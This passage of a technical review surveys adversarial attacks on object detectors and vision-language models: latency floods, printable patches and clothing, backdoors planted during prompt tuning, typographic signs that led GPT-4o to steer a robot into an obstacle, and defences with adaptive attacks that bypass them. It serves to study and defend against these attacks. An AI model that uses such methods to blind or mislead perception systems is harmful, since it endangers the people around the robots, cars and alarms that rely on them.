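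They added this step to four attacks, crafted images on two small YOLO models (the surrogates), and tested ten detectors on COCO photographs. The detectors averaged 40.2 mAP without an attack, 17.9 under the original attacks, and 5.3 under the corrected ones. These averages include each surrogate's own score, which makes the attacks look slightly stronger. With pixel values changed by at most 10 points, RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, fell from 51.9 to 19.3 under one of the original attacks and to 5.7 under the corrected version.

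Most of the gap appears to come from the attacks and the choice of surrogate. Some may still come from the detector, because RT-DETR takes its features from a convolutional backbone and Liang and Pun did not test DINO. Testing a corrected attack, made on a surrogate with a Swin backbone, against the large DINO would settle the matter. Until someone does this, an operator who switches to DINO gains protection against perturbations made on old models, but should expect that protection to shrink once attackers use newer ones.

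### Attacks that slow a detector down

A detector in a car or robot has to respond in time as well as correctly. An attacker can delay it through non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes duplicate boxes. In a common version, the program compares each box it keeps with all the boxes that remain. If none of the boxes overlap, 100 boxes take 4,950 comparisons and 20,000 take about 200 million.

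Daedalus, an early attack on this step, raises the confidence of candidate boxes and shrinks them so that they no longer overlap. The program therefore doesn't delete them, and the output fills with false objects. Phantom Sponges produces a similar excess of boxes, but mainly to slow the program down, and it tries to leave the real detections intact. It needs only one perturbation for all images, so someone able to alter a camera's video feed could calculate it once and add it to every frame. Attacking every frame with Daedalus would be impractical because it takes a minute or more per image.

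Winter and colleagues found that Phantom Sponges cut mAP by only 2–19%, depending on the detector, but they did not measure how long the detectors took. mAP can understate this kind of attack because false boxes lower average precision only if they rank above real ones. If a detector finds all four stop signs in a test set and also reports 20,000 false ones with lower confidence, its average precision for stop signs is still 100%. False boxes would not change the recall that PADetBench uses, whatever their rank. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, warn that an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice such an attack.

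The delay can be large on small computers. *Overload* (2023) tested a similar attack on YOLOv5s running on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a computer for robots and cameras. The attack increased the detector's processing time about 13-fold from its normal 16 milliseconds or so per image, cutting its speed from roughly 60 images a second to fewer than 5. For more than 90% of images, the detector passed more than 20,000 ghost objects to non-maximum suppression. Nguyen and colleagues cite a requirement of at least 10 frames a second for monitoring traffic and 2 to 3 for monitoring people walking through an area, so the same attack could make a detector too slow for traffic but leave it fast enough for pedestrians.

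Results vary greatly with the equipment. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) ran the Overload attack on detectors converted to two faster software formats and found that they took between 1.1 and 13.5 times as long as usual. Gu and colleagues add that the results also depend on settings such as the confidence threshold and any limit on how many boxes enter the comparison. That limit bounds the work, whereas a limit on how many boxes the detector finally reports does not, because the program has already made the comparisons by then.

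Detectors without non-maximum suppression avoid this delay, but they can still report false objects, which the next program in the chain has to process. *TrackFlood* (2026) demonstrated that a large number of these false objects can overload a tracker while the detector runs at its usual speed.

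## Vision-language models used in place of detectors

Most of the detectors described so far recognise a fixed list of objects chosen before training. To find anything else, an operator has to collect labelled examples and retrain the network. Two newer kinds of system accept a request in words instead. Open-vocabulary detectors match the words with parts of the image, and some vision-language models give the object's location as text.

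In October 2026, Liang, Luo and Yuan (*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*) compared both kinds of vision-language model with ordinary detectors to find out whether a patch worn on the body hides people from the models as well as it does from detectors.

### From a request in words to a box

An open-vocabulary detector turns the request into an embedding and compares it with the features of many regions of the image. The similarity between a region and the words is the confidence score, and the operator discards boxes below a threshold, as with any other detector. These detectors often process language only shallowly. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of them, Grounding DINO, marked every apple in a picture when the request was for red ones.

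An attacker can also plant a hidden weakness in these detectors while they are being adapted to a new task. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes one that made Grounding DINO miss or mislabel objects but left its accuracy on ordinary images high.

A vision-language model produces its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. To mark an object, it writes four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box. Many models use a scale from 0 to about 1,000, whatever the size of the picture. If a photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and a person spans pixels 500 to 700 across and 300 to 900 down, a model using a scale of 0 to 1,000 should write 250, 300, 350, 900.

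Models write box coordinates in several ways. Jiang and colleagues gave their model, Rex-Omni, a special token for each of the 1,000 possible coordinate values, so a box needs only four tokens instead of about 15. Other models write the coordinates as ordinary text. Some put markers around them, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes. Rex-Omni writes "None" when the object is absent.

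None of these formats includes a confidence score. The network calculates a probability for each token, but the written answer does not include these probabilities. A user can ask for a score, and *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a number between 0 and 1. The model generates that number like the rest of its answer, so it may be only weakly related to the real chance of an error.

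### One test for eleven models

Liang and colleagues tested three detectors with fixed lists of objects, three open-vocabulary detectors and five vision-language models. The vision-language models had at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a computer inside a robot or a camera. The researchers adapted the method that Thys and colleagues used for their cardboard square in 2019. They optimised a separate patch for each model on 1,324 photographs and tested it on 331 others. Every photograph showed exactly one person. The patch covered the middle of the body and left the head and limbs visible.

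For an ordinary detector, the optimisation lowered the highest "person" confidence in the image; for an open-vocabulary detector, the strongest match between any region and the word "person"; and for a vision-language model, the probability of the token that begins the box.

Any patch covers part of the body, so even a plain one can make a model fail. To control for this, Liang and colleagues first pasted a grey square where the crafted patch would go and kept only the images in which the model still found the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these images on which the model fails once the crafted patch replaces the grey one.

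Suppose a model still finds the person in 90 of 100 images with the grey patch, and the crafted patch makes it miss the person in 45 of those 90. The conditional rate is 50%. If the model also fails on the other ten images under the crafted patch, the raw rate is 55%, but this includes ten failures that any square would have caused. Subtracting those ten gives 45%, which is too low because it still divides by 100, although the pattern could only make a difference on 90 images.

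The table gives the conditional rate for each model and divides it by type of failure.

| Model | Type | Conditional rate | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | fixed list | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO26s | fixed list | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0% | 3.1% |
| RT-DETRv2 | fixed list | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
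| Grounding DINO, base | open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1% | 0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | vision-language | 14.3% | 0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

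Liang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models can be as vulnerable as detectors. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B did fail about as often as the base version of Grounding DINO, but the average failure rate was 31% for the five vision-language models and 57% for the six detectors. Taken at face value, these figures favour the vision-language models, though replacing a detector with one of them does not guarantee an improvement.

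The test photographs included 41 of people in T-shirts with patterns designed to fool older detectors. Before the researchers added their own patches, every model found at least 95% of these people, so the shirts had no visible effect. This agrees with the *AdvSerial* tests of old patterns on newer detectors. When the new patches were added to the same photographs, YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3-2B each missed the person in every image where they had still found them with a grey square added instead.

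### Three ways to fail

How a model fails depends largely on how it produces its output. An ordinary detector drops any box that scores below a threshold, so most of its failures are missing boxes. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a particular token. If the patch makes that token unlikely enough, they write no box, which accounts for about 97% of their failures.

The other three language models write coordinates as ordinary text and have no such token. They nearly always produced a box, and when they failed, the box was usually in the wrong place. However, the format does not guarantee a box. When Liang and colleagues worded the request differently, MiniCPM-V 4.6 gave none on 7–9% of the images.

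A model that always produces a box may still place it badly. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the failure rate from 20.1% to 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B, but only to 62.8% for InternVL3-2B. At 0.9, a box of the right height but 11% too narrow fails, so many of the extra failures could be small errors at the edges. Such errors would matter for a robot reaching for an object, but hardly for an intruder alarm.

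Liang and colleagues also tried the patches on 999 street photographs from Waymo, the self-driving car company, without re-optimising them. Some models that had mostly returned no box now returned wrong ones. In this table, "wrong box" combines boxes on the patch with boxes elsewhere.

| Model | No box, test photographs → Waymo | Wrong box, test photographs → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7% → 4.6% | 1.0% → 30.8% |
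| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4% → 8.9% | 1.9% → 6.4% |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 49.4% → 8.8% | 14.2% → 53.3% |
| Grounding DINO, base | 29.9% → 1.4% | 25.0% → 38.9% |
| YOLO11s | 72.8% → 81.5% | 5.5% → 4.6% |

The InternVL3-2B result rests on only 305 of the 999 images, because the model failed on the rest even with a grey patch. Without any patch, it found 27.6% of the Waymo pedestrians, so in a car its ordinary misses would be a more urgent problem than clothing designed to fool it.

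### When a wrong box is worse than none

A program that receives a wrong box has no way to distinguish it from a right one without a confidence score to filter by. Liang and colleagues consider a box on the patch the worst case, because it also distorts any measurement based on the box's size. If a person appears 300 pixels high and the box covers only a 50-pixel patch, a robot that estimates distance from the height of the box would judge the person to be six times as far away as they are.

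A wrong box can also do more damage to a tracker than a missing one. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a common tracker design that keeps a lost object's track for 60 frames, or two seconds of video. An attacker who only erases the box has to succeed in all 60 frames. If the attacker replaces it with a box shifted slightly to one side, the tracker calculates that the object is moving that way. After two or three frames of this on average, the predicted position is so far off that the tracker no longer matches the real object to its track. Attacking three frames in a row this way worked nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

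Their attack placed the false box carefully, though. A tracker might discard a box far from the object as a passing error, because it would not match the object's track. Liang and colleagues did not try to control where the wrong boxes went, but *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible. Faint perturbations made MiniGPT-v2 place its box in the top left corner of the picture about 62% of the time, whatever object the user had asked for.

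Liang and colleagues also argue that a missing box is safer than a misplaced one because the rest of the system can detect that it is missing. This holds only if a person is expected. Every image in their test contained a person, but a yard monitored at night is usually empty. If the model draws no box for an intruder, the alarm receives the same output as it would for an empty yard, whereas a misplaced box would still set it off. Missing boxes are therefore the greater danger for an intruder alarm, although misplaced boxes are the greater danger for a robot or a car.

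### Strong models or weak attacks

The three language models with the lowest rates are the only three without a special token to begin a box. They may be robust, or the attack may have suited them badly, because it was designed to stop a box from appearing and these models nearly always write one anyway.

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. MiniGPT-v2 also writes coordinates as ordinary text, and it located about 81% of the objects described to it. Accuracy fell to 33.9% when the perturbation lowered the probability of the correct box text, and to 23.2% when it pushed the image's embedding away from the original, so attacking the text was less effective. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) likewise attacks only the part of the model that processes images, and reports strong results on several open models with less computation.

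Both papers perturbed the whole image, so they do not show how much a better patch would achieve. Still, their results make it risky to treat the 9.2% for MiniCPM-V 4.6 as the worst an attacker could do.

The rate also depends on how the request is worded. With the same patch, the rate for MiniCPM-V 4.6, the most robust language model in the main test, rose to 42.7% under one alternative wording, while the rate for InternVL3-2B, the most vulnerable, fell to as low as 28.0%. With those wordings, their order would have been reversed. The rate for LFM2.5-VL-3B fell from 14.3% to about 2% under all three alternatives, presumably because the researchers had optimised its patch for the original wording.

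The results for detectors depend on the confidence threshold in much the same way. The base version of Grounding DINO failed on 3.6% of images at a threshold of 0.1, 54.9% at 0.3 (the threshold used in the main test) and 77.4% at 0.4. A low threshold lets through more false boxes, but the test did not penalise them, because a model passed if any of its boxes fitted the person. An operator who lowers the threshold to resist patches may therefore get more false alarms.

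Liang and colleagues also pasted every patch into the image file rather than photographing printed patches, and "physical" in their title means only that the patches were designed to be printable. They simulated rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%, a narrow range for outdoor use. They had full access to each model and tested each patch only on the model it was made for, so the results don't show whether a patch made for one model would work on another. They chose photographs of one person because the vision-language models tend to return a single box. The test therefore doesn't show how these models would behave in a crowd, where a box that misses the wearer might land on someone else.

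### Misleading words in the scene

The patches optimised for vision-language models contained shapes that resemble text, while those for detectors had fine, busy patterns. Liang and colleagues did not test whether the resemblance matters, but real words can mislead models that link images with language. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, credit this discovery to Goh and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that CLIP could misclassify an object because of text in the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack. An attacker can carry it out with handwritten text and needs neither optimisation nor access to the model.

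Azuma and Matsui showed that writing a wrong word on an object also affects open-vocabulary detectors. They wrote a wrong word inside the box of every object in COCO photographs and ran RegionCLIP, a detector based on CLIP. When they supplied the correct boxes, so that the detector only had to name the contents, its average precision fell from 65.5 to 25.0. When it had to find the boxes itself, its average precision fell from 29.6 to 11.0.

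*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of real photographs for this purpose. Nine people photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word lay beside an object, such as a clock with a note that read "taxi." For comparison, the researchers painted over the writing and left the note in place. The word lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points.

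Larger vision-language models had to choose between the object and the written word:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models process images with the same network, so Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger language model. Compact models like those Liang and colleagues tested may therefore be among the easiest to mislead with words.

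More recent measurements show that the weakness persists. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 600 pictures. Accuracy averaged 89% on the original pictures and 57% on the same pictures with misleading text added. Changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy only to 65%, while removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%. The models were therefore responding mainly to what the words meant. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) included newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and tested whether models could tell real photographs from AI-made ones. Overlaid text caused errors across the model families tested, and instructions caused more errors than random characters of the same length.

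*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested CloudTrack, a system that does the job of a detector by helping a drone find an object from a description. Grounding DINO first marks the candidates, and a vision-language model then checks which one fits. The researchers digitally added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a civilian car, and the system identified it as the patrol car it was looking for. With GPT-4o as the checker, these attacks succeeded in 92% of images, and in none without the text. Well-chosen words in plain colours worked 87% of the time, while poorly chosen words never worked, even in optimised colours.

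A person might make the same mistake with the patrol car, because markings are the normal way to tell whose car it is. The errors are harder to excuse in another test, where Burbano and colleagues put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle whose path was blocked. GPT-4o ordered it to proceed in 88% of images when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. In one answer, the model identified the risk of a collision but still followed the sign. The comparison images had no sign at all, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of a new object in view.

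Written words can also change the label while the box stays correct. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing the name of the wanted object in the rooms of a simulated household robot. The stickers misled the robot in 40 of the 59 trials in which the researchers could attribute a failure to them, and in some it picked up and delivered the wrong object. They say the robot's original detector, DETIC, was not susceptible to written words, but they had added a step in which CLIP could override DETIC's labels, to imitate other robots that rely on CLIP. Adding such a step to recognise more kinds of object may therefore also make a robot vulnerable to written words.

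These models have to read signs, labels and charts, so ignoring all text isn't a practical defense against these attacks. Lu and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no access to the model's parameters. Their program finds text that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the program accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one. This corrected 68–75% of the errors caused by misleading text and made about 1% of the originally correct answers wrong. But searching every picture for text, and running the model on both copies whenever the text could affect the answer, could be too slow for live video on a small computer.

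## Testing the defences against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch, unlike the words on a sign, carries no useful information, so many defences try to find it and paint over it before the image reaches the detector. The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images so that patches affect it less.

### Finding and removing the patch

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) present SAC, a defence that adds two steps before an existing detector without retraining it. In the first step, a small network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks the pixels above 0.5. They trained this network first on 55,000 attacked images, then on patches crafted to fool it.

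The marked area may have gaps, and an attacker may try to create more. The second step fills them in, assuming that the patch is a square of known size. The program compares the marked pixels with a square of that size at every position in the image and applies one rule:

cover the whole square Q if d(M, Q) / s² ≤ γ

M is the set of marked pixels, d is the number of pixels on which M and Q disagree, s is the side of the square, and γ (gamma) is the tolerated share of errors. With a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a γ of 0.2, the first step can get 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels wrong and the program will still cover the entire patch, because the patch's true position is one of the squares that pass. If the patch size is unknown, the program tries several sizes. The guarantee does not cover how often the first step will be accurate enough.

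Patches of this size cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO to about 14. The SAC defence raised it to 45, close to the 49 that the detector scored on clean images with or without SAC.

### Training the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training combines the attacker's calculation with the ordinary training of a network:

minimise over θ the average of [maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over δ]

The part in brackets is the attack, which searches for the most harmful change δ to each training image. The outer part adjusts the detector's parameters θ to reduce the resulting error. The attack has to be recalculated as the detector changes, and a patch attack also requires choosing where to place the patch on each object.

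*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with less computation. It places a square at a random position on about half of the objects, because the detector could learn to locate objects by their patches if the position were fixed. It divides the square into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where a change affects the detector's error most. It then alters those tiles by up to 64 points on the 255-point scale and adds a perturbation of up to 4 points to the whole image. It uses a single gradient calculation both to strengthen the attack and to update the detector.

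Li and colleagues added the faint perturbation because patterned clothing covers much more of a person than a patch does. When they trained Faster R-CNN on patches alone, its average precision for people in one kind of patterned clothing was 1.6. Adding the perturbation raised it to about 25, and choosing the tiles by gradient raised it to at least 60.

### Eleven defences on the same images

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each into 1,000 photographs. Most of the patches were meant to hide people. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but, in the main test, did not take the defence into account.

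Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 with patches. The table gives the scores for nine defences, with clean-image results from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. The last column gives each defence's lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Clean images | With patches | Worst case |
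|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | areas that a network trained on clean images cannot reproduce | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | areas that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | patches, using a second detector | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | patches, as an extra class of object | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | patches, pixel by pixel | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
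| Jedi | areas with unusually irregular detail | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | patches, using an image generator | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All nine defences helped on average, but even with NutNet, the detector scored 16 points lower on patched images than it did undefended on clean ones. SAC recovered only about half of the lost accuracy here, though it had restored most of it in its developers' own test. Some of the others are too slow for live video. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image. NutNet needs 71 milliseconds, which is still too slow to process every frame from a 25-frame-a-second camera on the same equipment.

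The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning that a mathematical proof covers every patch within stated limits. In a test with one patch per scene, they scored 69–71, against 86–87 for NutNet. That comparison undervalues them, because they are designed to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the patches in this test were not adapted to any defence. But the proof does not apply if the attacker uses a larger patch or more patches than it allows, and the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

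### Why finding the patch is not enough

Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this as the overlap between the area the defence covered and the patch. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate. NutNet was only average at locating patches, but it left the attacker with the lowest success rate.

Covering too much background and covering too little of the patch can produce the same overlap score. Suppose a patch has 100 pixels. A defence that covers all of them plus 300 pixels of background scores 100/400, or 25%, even though it removes the whole patch. A defence that covers only 25 of the patch's pixels and no background also scores 25%, but the other 75 pixels can still affect the detector.

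Against one set of patches, PAD and SAC had similar overlap scores (24% and 21%), but average precision for people was 74 with PAD and 49 with SAC. PAD's masks tend to cover background as well as the patch, while SAC's tend to be small.

A defence that covers too much of the image can also hide the person. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, PAD often mistook people for patches and did worse than many of the defences it had beaten on pasted patches. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored detection for fewer of the people wearing them, presumably because painting over a large patch hides more of the body. A buyer should therefore ask how often the detector finds the person after the defence has run.

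### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Some attackers use an image generator to make a patch that looks like a picture of something ordinary, such as a dog. Most defences barely improved detection against two such attacks. SAC changed average precision by less than 0.2 points. NutNet raised it by 7 and 10 points, compared with 38 points against patches made by the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues.

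These small gains make the natural-looking patches seem more dangerous than they are. Disguising a patch as a dog picture makes it much less effective. Without any defence, the detectors scored 71–73 on people with the dog pictures but only 34 on people with the 2019-style patches, so the defences had less accuracy to recover against the dog pictures. With NutNet running, the detectors still scored higher against the dog pictures (80–81) than against the older patches (72).

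Zheng and colleagues suggest that defences miss these patches because the patches are unlike those the defences learned from. The usual explanation was that these patches lack the fine, abrupt detail of ordinary adversarial patches, but Zheng and colleagues measured that detail and found little difference. They also compared sets of patches using Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the difference between the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. For patches made on Faster R-CNN, the distance between two ordinary kinds was 57, while the distance from one of these kinds to the dog pictures was about 150.

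One kind of ordinary patch, made on YOLOv2, supports this explanation. It did not look natural but was also far from the others, and with NAPGuard running it cut average precision to 47, compared with 73 for a more typical kind.

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch finders on their own images, which raised average precision by a mean of 15 points. Against a type of patch missing from the new training set, SAC improved from 4 to 71, but Ad-YOLO improved only from 18 to 22.

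Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested an extreme case by training simple patch finders on one patch at a time. The best one classified about 99% of images correctly when tested on the same patch. When tested on nine other patches, a different patch finder did best, averaging 80% on COCO photographs. A defence chosen for its score on familiar patches could therefore be the wrong choice against new ones.

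### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the patch with knowledge of the defence. Code for many of these defences is public, so an attacker can include a defence in the calculation and produce a patch that fools both the detector and the patch finder. To counter LGS, which looks for abrupt changes, the attacker can require a smoother patch. Testing a defence only with patches designed without knowledge of it can show only that it stops uninformed attackers.

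Zheng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that could substantially bypass the defences. SAC was easy to defeat, while PAD's performance fell least. DIFFender's performance fell less than NutNet's because its image generator is partly random, which makes the attacker's calculation harder. Jedi and Zmask also remained relatively effective, because a patch is weaker when it avoids the irregular detail or strong signals that they detect.

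PAD's result may be partly due to a weak attack. The researchers could not calculate gradients through the large segmentation model PAD uses, so they only required the patch to resemble its surroundings. An attacker with a good substitute for those gradients might do better.

Li and colleagues also tested defences on Faster R-CNN with adaptive attacks. The table shows average precision for people. The two clothing patterns are AdvTexture, which repeats across the cloth, and AdvCaT, which resembles camouflage.

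| Defence | Clean photographs | 2019-style patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where the patches were not designed to defeat the defences, Faster R-CNN scored 81 with LGS and 86 with NAPGuard. In this adaptive test, it scored 24 and 47. The two tests used different photographs and patches, so the falls are only approximate. Within the adaptive test, though, the detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. The score with SAC fell only from 66 to 57, although Zheng and colleagues had found SAC easy to bypass. The result of an adaptive test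 evidently depends on how strong an attack the tester can design.

Patterned clothing defeated all ten defences in this test that did not rely on adversarial training, and none of them scored above 6. The size of the clothing is part of the reason. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Against patches of the usual size, FNC kept average precision above 53, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. When the patches were one and a half times as wide, an adaptive attack removed this benefit.

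The same study shows that adversarial training can seem more effective than it is when tested only against attacks designed for an undefended detector. A detector trained on faint perturbations scored 63 against a simulated clothing pattern designed to fool the undefended detector, but 6 against one designed to fool the trained detector. With printed clothes, the trained detector missed the wearer in 5% of images for the first type of pattern and 77% for the second.

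Because an attacker may not know which defence a camera uses, the researchers designed one pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN together: undefended, adversarially trained and with FNC. Clothes printed with the pattern hid the wearer in at least 65% of images under each of nine defences, seven of which were not used in designing it. The success rate was lowest against adversarial training, at 65%, followed by a defence that looks for irregular detail, at 70%.

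These results also cast some doubt on PBCAT's lead. The detector that scored 6 here scored 30.5 and 39.6 in the table. Its score is probably lower here because this attack could set every point of the clothing freely, without having to repeat a pattern or imitate camouflage. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against such clothing, so its scores of 60 and 56 may be too optimistic.

An attacker can also respond to each round of retraining with a new patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated this cycle on YOLOv10. Patches from later rounds did more damage than those from the first. Retraining helped, but the detectors regained only part of their normal accuracy.

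### The price of adversarial training

PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision on clean photographs of people by less than one point. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the earlier method that used only faint perturbations. Li and colleagues describe this as comparable to standard training, but they give no time for training without attacks. Both methods need far less computing time than direct adversarial training on patches. When Liu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN that way for comparison with SAC, each pass through the COCO photographs took 32 hours on ten cards, and they made ten passes.

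PBCAT also has to start from an adversarially trained backbone. None was available for YOLO, the detector family that industry uses most, so Li and colleagues did not test it. The benefit varied among the detectors they tested. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, PBCAT raised the score against the 2019-style patch only from 54 to 58, while training on faint perturbations alone lowered it to 30.

### Choosing the attacks to train on

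Winter and colleagues tested which attacks make the best training material. They retrained YOLOv3 on photographs altered with the whole-image perturbations from their benchmark, then measured its mAP. The OSFD attack causes errors of every kind, while EBAD makes the detector mislabel objects.

| Training images | Clean images | Under OSFD | Under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
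| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on one attack left the detector weaker against the other. Training on a mixture of the two came within about a point of the best score against each, and reduced accuracy on clean images less than training on EBAD alone. Winter and colleagues conclude that training works best when it combines strong attacks with different goals.

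Diluting the training set with clean images hurt robustness much more than it helped performance on clean images. When the share of training images altered by another attack, CAA, was cut from all to a quarter, the detector regained 2 points on clean images, but its score under OSFD fell from 53 to 23.

The clean-only row is a useful control because retraining on clean photographs from the same collection as the test raised the score under a weak version of EBAD from 22 to 49. Without it, readers could attribute a gain from more familiar pictures to adversarial training. Winter and colleagues appear to have made the test images on the original YOLOv3, not on each retrained version. If so, the results show resistance to known attacks, and an adaptive attack would probably lower the scores. The experiment did not include patches.

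### Noisy images and infrared cameras

Cameras add noise, especially in poor light, and most patch tests leave it out. Kumar and Agarwal added artificial noise to COCO photographs containing patches that other researchers had designed for image classifiers. The patches alone lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 36.7 to 33.4, and patches with noise lowered it to 15.9. The newer YOLOv11's mAP fell from 45.7 to 41.5 with patches alone and to 25.5 with patches and noise.

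They give no scores for noise alone, so the noise itself may have caused much of the second fall. However, their tests on classifiers suggest that noise does strengthen the patch. On one network, the attack's success rate rose from 46% to about 78% when they added noise. That rate apparently counts only pictures that the network gave the attacker's chosen label, which noise alone would rarely produce.

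Adding an infrared camera does not necessarily protect a detector from adversarial patches, even though a printed pattern need not change how warm an object looks. Detectors that combine visible and infrared images rely on an object being in the same place in both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this by adding a patch resembling rust or dried mud and shifting the object slightly in the infrared image. On aerial pictures of vehicles, the attack cut a YOLOv8 detector's mAP from 84 to 20, while the best earlier attack left it at 61. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 52%, but two methods that clean up the image or its features reduced it only to 73–75%.

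A printed patch alone could not reproduce the whole attack, because the program also edits the infrared file, erasing the vehicle and pasting it back a short distance away. Zhu and colleagues say this shift represents the mismatch between the two cameras when the scene is moving, but a patch on a car would not cause that mismatch. Without the shift, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44% of the time against COMO, another detector that combines both kinds of image, and even this figure relies on a learned estimate of how the patch's colours would appear in infrared. The printed clothing that hid people from visible-thermal detectors is better evidence that an attacker can defeat both cameras without access to the image files.

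## Red-teaming a fielded vision system: the SABER programme

Zhu and colleagues could shift a vehicle in an infrared image only because they had access to the image file. Most of the other experimenters also gave the attacker some advantage, such as a copy of the detector. A red team has to find out whether an attacker could get such an advantage in practice, and what the attack would then do to the whole system.

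*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the US military's research agency DARPA, quotes a definition of "red team" from NIST, the US standards institute. Under this definition, a red team is a group of people with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. It aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders.

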